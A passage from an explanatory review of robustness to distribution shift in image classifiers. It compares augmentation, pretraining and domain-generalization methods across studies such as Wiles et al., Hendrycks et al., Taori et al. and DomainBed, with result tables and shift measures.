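- one learned augmentation: CycleGAN
- five domain-generalization algorithms: IRM, CORAL, DANN, Domain MixUp and SagNet
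- two adaptive methods: JTT and BN-Adapt
- two forms of representation learning: the β-VAE and pretraining on ImageNet

GroupDRO, VREx and DeepAugment were not in the study, so it provides no evidence about them.

All methods except the architectures and the β-VAE used a ResNet18 on the four simple datasets and a ResNet50 on Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds. Under spurious correlation and low-data drift, each seed also selected a different set of N images, which matters when N is as small as 1. For each seed, they tried a few hyperparameter settings, usually three learning rates, and for some methods they also varied the weight of a penalty. They then kept the model with the highest validation accuracy.

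According to the preprint, that validation set was in-distribution, but in the conference paper Wiles and colleagues describe a validation set "which matches the distribution of the test set". The released code, *Distribution Shift Framework*, fits the later description because it applies the shift to the training images but not to the validation images. If the published results came from the same procedure, Wiles and colleagues selected the final models partly using images with the rare or missing attribute values, even where no such images occurred in training. Someone who does not know what shift to expect has no such images and might select worse models.

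The choice of validation images seems to have had little effect on the ranking of methods. For unseen-attribute shift on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, the researchers selected models once with in-distribution validation images and once with images from other hospitals or locations. The relative performance of the methods was similar in both cases. Out-of-distribution validation gave slightly higher accuracy on Camelyon17, and in-distribution validation gave the best accuracy on iWildCam. The paper reports no such comparison for the other two shifts.

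### The winner changed with the shift

For spurious correlation and low-data drift, Wiles and colleagues report each method's percentage change from the ResNet baseline, averaged over datasets and seeds. For unseen-attribute shift, they rank the methods from 1 to 19 on each dataset and seed, then compare median ranks.

| Shift | Best overall | Other methods that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | ImageNet augmentation, pretraining |
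| Low-data drift | Pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain-generalization algorithms |
| Unseen-attribute shift | Pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, other heuristic augmentations |

CycleGAN did best under spurious correlation, which fits its design, because it breaks the link between attribute and label. It also helped on the other two shifts, but less than pretraining did. CycleGAN had the advantage of using attribute labels, which pretraining and ImageNet augmentation use only through the resampling in the standard setup.

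None of the 19 methods ranked first on all three shifts, but that doesn't mean the choice of method is arbitrary. CycleGAN, pretraining and ImageNet augmentation did well on all three, although their order changed from one shift to another.

### Large gains over the baseline

Wiles and colleagues presented their results as partly good news. After Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's discouraging comparison, they had asked whether the field had made any progress over ERM. They concluded that it had, because pretraining and both kinds of augmentation produced large gains in many cases. Pretraining greatly improved performance on all four simple datasets.

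Under spurious correlation and low-data drift, the gains of CycleGAN and pretraining are more impressive because they came on top of weighted resampling.

ImageNet augmentation may be the most surprising success. It consists only of random crops and colour changes, yet it generally improved accuracy on all three shifts. AugMix, RandAugment and AutoAugment use more operations, and their results varied more. A later section covers tests of single operations, which help explain why.

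The more specialized methods helped less. Domain-generalization algorithms sometimes improved results, mostly under low-data drift and unseen-attribute shift, and DANN was generally the best of them. But they were rarely much better than heuristic augmentation, even though they require domain labels and more complicated training. JTT and BN-Adapt did not consistently beat the baseline, and the β-VAE helped little, if at all.

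### Different winners on the same shift

Even within one type of shift, the best method depended on the dataset. Under unseen-attribute shift, pretraining was best on the simple datasets, but not on the two real-world ones. Augmentation and DANN were best on Camelyon17, where the test images came from a new hospital, while the ViT and the MLP were best on iWildCam, where the test images came from new camera locations.

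The iWildCam result is hard to explain by model size. The ViT was the largest architecture in the study and the MLP the smallest, with the ResNets in between. The ViT was also difficult to train, did not converge with small batches, and often performed worse than the others on the remaining datasets. Wiles and colleagues found no strict rule connecting size with accuracy under shift, and deeper ResNets were only sometimes better than shallow ones.

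Neither the ViT nor the MLP is a convolutional network. Perhaps ResNets pick up background details that are useful at the training locations and misleading at new ones. The study did not test this guess.

Pretraining also did not help on the real-world datasets in other settings, such as under spurious correlation on Camelyon17. Features learned from ImageNet's photographs of everyday objects and animals may transfer poorly to stained tissue. This explains the results on iWildCam less well, because that dataset consists of animal photographs.

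The best method also depends on which attribute is the label. When the researchers swapped the roles of shape and colour on dSprites, every method solved the unseen-attribute task almost perfectly. A claim that a method is "best under unseen-attribute shift" therefore needs to specify the label.

### Noisy labels and small training sets

Two further experiments kept the type of shift fixed and changed the quality or quantity of the training data. Both used low-data drift.

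In the first, Wiles and colleagues set N to 10 and replaced some of the training labels with random ones, as a crude model of human labelling errors. The default settings in *Distribution Shift Framework* are severe, with replacement rates of 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. On dSprites, a random label is right a third of the time, so a rate of 70% leaves about 53% of the labels correct. At 100%, the labels contain no information about the images. The methods' relative performance stayed reasonably consistent as the noise varied. Label noise, at least of this uniform kind, therefore seems to matter less for the choice of method than the type of shift. Real labelling is often subject to systematic errors, such as confusing two similar species, which the experiment did not cover.

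Training set size had a larger effect. In the second experiment, the researchers reduced the total number of images, n, while keeping the ratio N/n at 0.001. The default totals in the code are 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000, so the smallest training set has only one image with a rare attribute value. As the training set shrank, heuristic augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation remained robust.

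Heuristic augmentation was least reliable when images were scarce, even though altered copies are an obvious substitute for more data. One possible reason is that heavy alterations make the task harder, and a few original images give the network too little information to learn both the task and the variations. Pretraining avoids this problem because the network has done much of its learning before it sees the small dataset.

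The experiment also showed that under low-data drift, whether heuristic augmentation is a good choice depends on the number of images, even when the proportion of rare ones is the same.

### Limits of the comparison

Most of the main results are averages over six datasets, four of which contain simple shapes or toys. A method that does very well on those four can have the best average even if it doesn't help on the other two, which contain tissue and wildlife images. Pretraining comes close to this under unseen-attribute shift. Its high overall rank is therefore good evidence that it helps with simple objects in new colours or from new viewing angles, but much weaker evidence that it helps with images from new hospitals.

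Averaging percentage changes can also mislead. Suppose the baseline scores 20% on one dataset and 80% on another, and a method scores 30% and 72%. If percentage change means relative change, the method gains 50% on the first dataset and loses 10% on the second, for an average gain of 20%. Yet its mean accuracy rises only from 50% to 51%, and it is worse than the baseline on one of the two datasets. Ranks, on the other hand, don't show whether the best method won by ten points or a tenth of a point.

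Wiles and colleagues plot the accuracy of every method on every dataset, with the variation across seeds, so readers can check the averages by eye. They did not publish the underlying numbers in tables, and in May 2024 the description of Google DeepMind's code repository still listed the raw results as a future addition. This makes it difficult for others to calculate how large or reliable a particular difference is.

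The researchers did only modest tuning, and they say their results are representative of each method but not necessarily the best it can achieve. For IRM, they tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 10. In the previous section's invented example of coloured shapes, IRM needed a weight of about 19 to stop relying on colour. That figure does not carry over directly to other data, but it shows how a narrow search could miss the setting at which a method starts to work.

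Part of pretraining's gain over the baseline on dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D might come from larger input images rather than from the pretrained weights. The pretrained network received images resized to 224 by 224 pixels, whereas the images in those datasets measured 64 by 64. Enlarging an image adds no information, but it lets a convolutional network process the same object in finer steps.

The networks were also small by present standards. A ResNet18 has 11 million weights and a ResNet50 has 24 million, while the largest vision models now have billions. Pretraining used ImageNet, which is far smaller than the collections of web images that developers have used since. The ViT was trained from scratch, although transformers usually depend on pretraining, so its weak results on most datasets are a poor guide to how it would perform in normal use. Wiles and colleagues warn that more data,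 or pretraining for all the methods, could change the methods' ranking.

Each experiment manipulated only two attributes. The shapes in Shapes3D also differ in size, orientation and the colours of the floor and walls, but these kept their usual distribution while the object colour shifted. In practice, a new hospital may differ in its equipment, its patients and its share of tumours all at once. Jeon and colleagues later used the same three types of shift but let several act together on different attributes (discussed in a later section).

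## Do methods that help with corruptions and renditions also help with geography and viewpoint?

Methods that help with corruptions and renditions mostly don't help with geography and viewpoint, or help only a little. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation sharply reduced a classifier's errors on renditions and corrupted photographs but made little difference on shopfronts in a new country. On photographs of clothing, changes in viewpoint, size and zoom reduced accuracy about as much for every method as for the baseline.

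Wiles and colleagues created shifts by changing how often known attributes occurred in training. Hendrycks and colleagues collected or selected test images that differ from the training set in one respect, such as style or country. They used their results to challenge a claim by Taori, Dave and colleagues that robustness to simulated image damage rarely carries over to real changes.

### The five test sets

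Three of the test sets are for networks trained on ImageNet:

- *ImageNet-R* contains the 30,000 renditions described earlier, mostly from Flickr.
- *ImageNet-C* applies Hendrycks and Dietterich's fifteen simulated corruptions to ImageNet photographs. Its score, mean corruption error (mCE), is the network's error as a percentage of the error of AlexNet, an early image classifier, averaged over the corruptions. A score above 100 is worse than AlexNet's.
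- *Real Blurry Images* contains 1,000 photographs from Flickr that were already blurry, so it can serve as a check on ImageNet-C's simulated blur.

The other two have their own training sets, and each of their shifted test sets changes one attribute:

- *StreetView StoreFronts* asks for the type of business in a street photograph, such as a bakery or a pharmacy. The 200,000 training images are from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all from a new camera system. The shifted test sets have an older camera, an earlier year (2017 or 2018) or a different country (France).
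- *DeepFashion Remixed* asks which garments appear in a photograph. In the 48,000 training images, the garment is of medium size, partly hidden, and seen from the side or back without zoom. Eight shifted test sets vary size, occlusion, viewpoint or zoom. The score is mean average precision (mAP), for which higher is better.

### Results for each method

The baseline is a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Style transfer repaints training images in the styles of artworks, and speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor. All figures except those for clothing measure errors, so lower is better. The photographs in the first column show the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R.

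| Method | Photographs, % error | Renditions, % error | Corruptions, mCE | Real blur, % error | French storefronts, % error | Shifted clothing, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.9 | 63.9 | 76.7 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 65.8 | 54.8 | – | 58.3 |
| Self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 70.0 | 56.5 | – | 55.3 |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 71.6 | – | – |
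| Speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 68.3 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 55.8 |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 69.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 60.4 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 51.7 | – | – |
| Larger network (ResNet-152) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 | 54.3 | – | 57.1 |

A dash means there is no reported result. The self-attention figure for clothing comes from a different module than the other figures in that row.

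DeepAugment, which distorts images with a damaged network, and AugMix, which blends chains of simple operations, worked best together. The combination lowered the error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error on photographs barely changed, so a general improvement at recognizing photographs cannot explain the gain.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet, lowered the error on renditions only to 62.8%, but it helped almost as much as AugMix on corruptions. Self-attention also helped more with corruptions than with renditions. In larger networks, it increased the error on renditions, from 58.7% to 60.0% for a ResNet-152.

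### How adversarial training narrows the gap but adds errors

Adversarial training searches for small changes to the training images that raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered images. In this experiment, no pixel could change by more than 4/255 of its range. The gap between the error rates on renditions and photographs fell from 56.0 to 43.5 points, the smallest of any method in the table. It shrank because error rose more on photographs (17.2 points) than on renditions (4.7 points).

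One plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns, which a tiny change can erase. If many of these patterns occur in photographs but not in cartoons or sculptures, relying less on them will raise the error more on photographs. As an extreme example, a classifier that guesses at random among 200 classes is wrong 99.5% of the time on both sets, so it has no gap between them. A smaller gap is therefore an improvement only if the error under shift also falls.

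### French storefronts and other regions

An older camera or an earlier year hardly affected the storefront classifier, whose error rose from 27.2% on new images like the training data to at most 28.6%. On French storefronts, its error was 56.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this increase to visibly different architecture and shop design.

None of the augmentations helped much. AugMix lowered the error in France to 55.4%, but about half of this small gain also appeared on in-distribution images. DeepAugment, the best single method on renditions, raised the error in France to 59.1%. It still had the smallest gap between France and the in-distribution test, 28.6 points against the baseline's 29.5, because its in-distribution error rose even more.

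The storefront experiment's evidence on geography comes from only one country, France. The researchers could keep each copy of the images for just 30 days, so they tested only augmentation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether pretraining or a larger network would have helped. It also didn't test DeepAugment and AugMix together.

In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of household objects, DollarStreet from 54 countries and GeoDE from six regions. Across these models, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of about 1.5 points on ImageNet-R but only 0.5 on DollarStreet.

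Richards and colleagues also measured how robustness methods changed a ResNet-50's accuracy gap between regions. AugMix narrowed the gap from 15.2 to 14.2 points on DollarStreet and from 5.0 to 3.1 on GeoDE. Adding DeepAugment narrowed it further on DollarStreet, to 13.5, but widened it to 5.2 on GeoDE. Most of the other methods also narrowed one gap and widened the other. As with adversarial training, these gaps alone do not show whether accuracy rose in any region.

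More representative training data had a much larger effect. Retraining only the final layer of a vision transformer on DollarStreet images raised its accuracy on other DollarStreet images from 23.5% to 76.8% and cut the regional gap from 17.1 to 5.5 points. Retraining on similar images largely removes the shift, but accuracy also rose from 65.4% to 77.0% on GeoDE, which the retraining did not use.

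### Viewpoint, size, occlusion and zoom

On DeepFashion Remixed, the baseline scored 77.6 in-distribution and 55.1 on average across the shifted test sets, a drop of 22.5 points. For the eight other methods, the drop was between 22.1 and 23.4 points. Pretraining gave the best shifted average, 58.3, but it raised the shifted and in-distribution scores equally, by 3.2 points. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that, in this setting, only in-distribution performance seemed to matter.

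Even a method designed for one of the shifts was not the best on that shift. Random Erasure, which deletes rectangles from training images to imitate occlusion, raised the score on heavily occluded garments from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which does not imitate occlusion, raised it to 43.2.

However, the averages hide one large improvement. When nobody was wearing the garment, which the dataset counts as a change of viewpoint, pretraining raised the score from 50.5 to 63.0 and style transfer raised it to 58.4. This test set alone accounts for almost half of pretraining's gain in the shifted average. The published table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how reliable the difference is, but the result suggests that these methods help with some changes of viewpoint more than the average implies.

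### The summary in plus and minus signs

Hendrycks and colleagues summarize their results in a table that they call a highly simplified account. A plus means the method helped, and a minus means there was either no clear evidence that it helped or evidence that it did not. Empty cells mark combinations they did not test.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Clothing | Storefronts |
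|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | |
| Diverse augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | |

ImageNet-A, an older dataset, contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Pretraining helped more than augmentation on this dataset, the reverse of the result on renditions. It raised accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, while DeepAugment with AugMix reached only 3.9%. Because the images were selected using one network's mistakes, networks that make different mistakes tend to score higher, so the results are less informative about a particular kind of shift.

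The minus signs mostly stand for small gains, not harm. Pretraining and the larger ResNet-152 each beat the baseline on every test set with a reported result. AugMix did too, except on two of the clothing test sets, where it tied on one and was 0.2 points behind on the other. But the gains from these methods were not substantial on every shift.

A single row for augmentation also hides differences between augmentation methods. DeepAugment did better than AugMix on renditions and corruptions but worse on storefronts and clothing.

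### Does robustness to simulated damage carry over to real images?

The encouraging results on renditions and real blur contradicted what other researchers had concluded from a much larger set of models. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard networks and 86 with a robustness method, such as special augmentation or adversarial training. They called a shift synthetic if it was created by altering existing images, and natural if the test images were unmodified.

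Their main objection to earlier work was that a method can raise accuracy under shift simply by producing a better classifier. To separate the two effects, they plotted each standard network's accuracy on an ordinary test set against its accuracy on a shifted one and fitted a line. *Effective robustness* is the distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

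Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracies on ordinary and shifted data, and β gives the shifted accuracy the line predicts. The fit uses the logit of each accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)), because the relation is closer to linear on that scale.

A model can lie above the line and still be worse than the one it started from, so Taori and colleagues added *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model f into model f′:

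$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 45% for a model with 60% ordinary accuracy, 63% for a model with 76%, and 68% for a model with 80%. The starting model has 76% ordinary accuracy and 63% shifted accuracy. The hypothetical methods below show why both measures are necessary.

| | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
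|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 68 | 0 | +5 |
| Method B | 76 | 68 | +5 | +5 |
| Method C | 60 | 50 | +5 | −13 |

Method A is a better classifier, but it loses the usual amount of accuracy under shift. Method C resembles the adversarially trained network on ImageNet-R, which loses less accuracy than expected but makes more mistakes. Only method B has both kinds of robustness.

By these measures, most robustness methods did little on natural shifts. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure, was only weakly correlated with effective robustness to corruptions (0.24) and almost uncorrelated with robustness to adversarial attacks (−0.05). Training on far more data was the main exception, but its benefits were small and inconsistent. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million additional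 images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

### The reply from renditions and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues responded to an early version of this work. Their main counterexample was ImageNet-R, where synthetic augmentation improved accuracy even though the images are real and unmodified. They also found that every method that helped with ImageNet-C helped with real blur.

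The ten networks ranked almost the same on simulated and real blur, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, calculated from their published averages. The sizes of the gains differed more. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on simulated blur by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but on real blur by only 7 points. ImageNet-C results were therefore a good guide to which methods would do better on real blur, but not to how much they would help.

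Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests and confirmed the gain on renditions, where a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points. But DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions, from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. This fits the weak results on DeepFashion Remixed.

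They also found an exception to the loss that Hendrycks and colleagues measured after adversarial training. A network that combined adversarial training with layers for removing noise from features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and a relative robustness of 5.7, so it recognized more renditions than its starting model.

Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with effective robustness on ImageNet-R across all the non-standard models, and 0.76 among models with robustness methods other than adversarial training. There is therefore evidence for Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that augmentation with synthetic changes can help on natural images, and also for Taori and colleagues' argument that a good average score on synthetic corruptions does not establish robustness to natural shifts in general. These conclusions conflict only if all "natural"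 shifts are alike, and the results for renditions, storefronts and ObjectNet suggest that they are not.

ImageNetV2 may also be a harsh test of robustness methods, because there may be little lost accuracy for them to recover. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to bias in how the images were selected, and estimated that only 3.6 points remained after a correction.

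### Later evidence on simulated corruptions

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) sorted forty corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. Models' robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones. A method that handles blur may therefore fail on colour changes, even though both are corruptions.

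Test sets that drew equally on all six categories predicted robustness to renditions better than ImageNet-C did, with an average correlation of 0.71 against 0.57. For ImageNetV2, however, Laugros and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 with ImageNet-C, far above the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found. The studies used different models and measures. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which can be smaller on both test sets just because a network is more accurate overall. They say the networks' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the networks ranged from a ResNet-18 to much larger models pretrained on extra data, so differences in overall accuracy may partly explain the higher correlation.

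Results on street scenes are similarly mixed. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compared models that label every pixel of a road scene. Average performance on fifteen simulated corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with performance in real bad weather and at night. For individual conditions, the correlation between simulated and real versions was 0.87 for snow and 0.35 for fog, and the correlation between simulated brightness changes and real night scenes was 0.27. The study did not adjust for performance in ordinary conditions, so the 0.76 correlation could partly reflect some models being better in all conditions. The low correlation for fog suggests that, even within corruption shift, a simulation may not reproduce the real condition it is named after.

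### The model pretrained on Instagram

The largest improvement on ImageNet-R came from pretraining, which had seemed to help very little in the main experiment. ResNeXt-101, a large network, misclassified 57.5% of the renditions after ordinary ImageNet training, but 24.2% after pretraining on the billion Instagram images. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error only to 47.9%. On ImageNet-C the augmentations did better, with an mCE of 44.5 compared with 51.7 for Instagram pretraining.

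This result may not show robustness to a new kind of image. ImageNet contains few drawings or paintings, but people post plenty of artwork on Instagram. Hendrycks and colleagues had no reason to think that the pretraining set left it out, and they could not inspect the images to check. If the network had already learned from cartoons and sculptures, ImageNet-R would be at least partly in-distribution for it. Taori and colleagues raised the same concern and asked the model's developers how common renditions were, but had no figure when they published. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues classified at least 7.9% of the images in another large web collection as renditions, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024).

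The weak result for ImageNet-21K suggests that more data alone is not enough, but it does not prove that renditions made the difference, because the Instagram set was also about seventy times larger and used hashtags as labels. Several networks pretrained on another large web collection, YFCC, which has 100 million Flickr images, had effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R. YFCC probably contains some renditions too, since Flickr was the main source of ImageNet-R. A small number of renditions in the training data may therefore not be enough.

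Effective robustness cannot settle the question either, because measuring it assumes that the ordinary test set is equally close to every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC. An ImageNet test set and a YFCC test set led to contradictory conclusions about which models were more robust. The paper proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets at once, which requires images from each training distribution.

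## Do domain-generalization algorithms each have a shift they are good at?

A few of them do, but the evidence is thin. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, three algorithms scored above empirical risk minimization (ERM) on one kind of shift and below it on another, and two algorithms did the reverse. On the kind of shift they were good at, the first three beat ERM by at most 1.3 points on any dataset, and the other two came out ahead only because of a single toy dataset of coloured digits.

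### DomainBed and the choice of a model

Early results for domain-generalization algorithms were hard to compare because researchers used different networks, datasets and tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, a common testbed. Its first version had nine algorithms, including ERM, and seven datasets. Rotated MNIST turns handwritten digits by different angles, and Colored MNIST changes how their colour correlates with their label. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet contain pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. VLCS combines four collections of photographs, and Terra Incognita has wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

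For each dataset, they held out one domain for testing, trained on the rest, and repeated this until every domain had been the test domain. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test domain. They repeated the whole study twice with new random choices, because a lucky hyperparameter search can make one algorithm look better than the others. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

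Someone still has to pick one of the 20 models, and in domain generalization there are no validation images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three selection rules:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training domains. It assumes that the new domain resembles them.
- *Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation* trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training domains, and averages their accuracy on the missing domains. The best settings then go into a final model that uses all the training domains. The assumption is that training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains.
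- *Test-domain validation* uses labelled images from the test domain. A real user would not have these, so this rule is an oracle. To limit the advantage, each algorithm could check only its 20 finished models.

The table gives average accuracies over all seven datasets, then results for Colored MNIST alone.

| Selection rule | ERM, average | Best algorithm, average | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
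|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) is related to CORAL and matches the domains' whole feature distributions. No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS (85.7% against 84.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's results to a larger network, stronger augmentation and careful tuning. They note that the same changes might improve other algorithms, but their own experiments with these changes produced no clear winner.

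IRM's results on Colored MNIST show how much the selection rule matters. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the colour classifier was right on 85% of the training images and the shape classifier on 75%. Validation images from the training domains have the same misleading colours, so training-domain validation favours the colour classifier and can cancel the effect of IRM's penalty. When labelled test-domain images were used for selection, IRM beat ERM by 11.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a domain-generalization algorithm without a selection rule is incomplete.

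MMD's lead also depends on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average is about 0.3 points below ERM's under both rules where it came first.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that pretrained weights can leak information about the test domain. For instance, a network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from over a million photographs, so the photographs in PACS are not really new to it.

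### Diversity shift and correlation shift

An average over seven datasets can hide an algorithm that is good at one kind of shift. Looking for such specialists, Ye and colleagues first measured which kind each dataset contains. They consider features z that should not determine the label, such as colour or background. Let p be the distribution of training data and q the distribution of test data. The set S contains the feature values that occur on only one side, and T contains those that occur on both. Then

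$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z) - q(z)|\, dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)} \sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\, dz$$

Diversity shift, D_div, measures how much of the training and test data has features that appear in only one of the two. Correlation shift, D_cor, measures how much the relation between shared features and the label changes from training to test. The square root in the D_cor formula gives little weight to features that are rare in either set. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

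Suppose there are two labels, and half the images are red and half green in both the training and test sets. Red images have the first label 90% of the time in training and 10% in testing, while green images have it 10% of the time in training and 90% in testing. For each colour, the square root is 0.5 and the sum over labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so each colour contributes 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and D_cor = ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. D_div is zero because both colours occur in both sets. If instead a third of the test images and none of the training images are blue, and colour is unrelated to the label, then D_div = ½ × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 and D_cor is zero.

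The two measures do not cover low-data drift, one of the three shifts that Wiles and colleagues tested. If a colour makes up 1% of the training images and a third of the test images, both measures are zero because the colour appears in both sets and its relation to the label stays the same.

The features z are not directly observable, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to predict, from an image and its label, whether the image belongs to the training or the test set. This requires finding features that differ between the sets, either in how often they occur or in how they relate to the label. The network's feature extractor reduces each image to eight numbers, which serve as z. Kernel density estimation, which turns sample points into a smooth distribution, then gives estimates of p and q. Regions where one density is practically zero count toward diversity shift, and regions where both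 are clearly positive count toward correlation shift. Ye and colleagues approximated the integrals using 10,000 random points.

Ye and colleagues checked their estimates of shift on coloured digits, and the check worked well. When they brought the colour pattern of the test set closer to that of the training set, the estimated correlation shift fell from 0.67 to 0. When they made the test digits blue, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. Their estimates for the seven benchmark datasets follow.

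| Dataset | What differs between training and testing | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | How colour goes with the digit's label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | How gender goes with hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
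| NICO | How background goes with animal or vehicle | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The division into two groups is clear, but some of the values are doubtful. The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of 0.80. ImageNet-R involves much the same change from photographs to drawings as PACS, yet its estimated diversity shift is only 0.06 and its estimated correlation shift is 0.21.

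### Two result tables with different leaders

Ye and colleagues trained ERM and 15 other algorithms on these datasets, using DomainBed's search procedure with a smaller network, ResNet-18 (or a two-layer network for Colored MNIST). Each algorithm got +1 for a dataset if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar, −1 if it was below, and 0 if it was inside. The table shows the sum of these scores for each group of datasets.

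| Algorithm | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Diversity score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
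| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| ERDG | 80.5 | 63.0 | 41.3 | 95.5 | −2 | 31.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 0 |
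| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |
| MTL | 81.2 | 62.9 | 38.9 | 95.0 | −2 | 29.3 | 87.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| Domain MixUp | 79.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 94.6 | −2 | 27.6 | 87.5 | 72.5 | −1 |
| ANDMask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| ARM | 81.0 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 93.5 | −3 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 67.3 | 0 |
| MLDG | 73.0 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 91.2 | −4 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 66.6 | −1 |

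RSC (representation self-challenging) mutes the features a network relies on most, so the network has to learn others. The other newly mentioned methods are also rules for training on data from several domains. IGA and ANDMask, for example, favour changes to the network that are consistent across domains.

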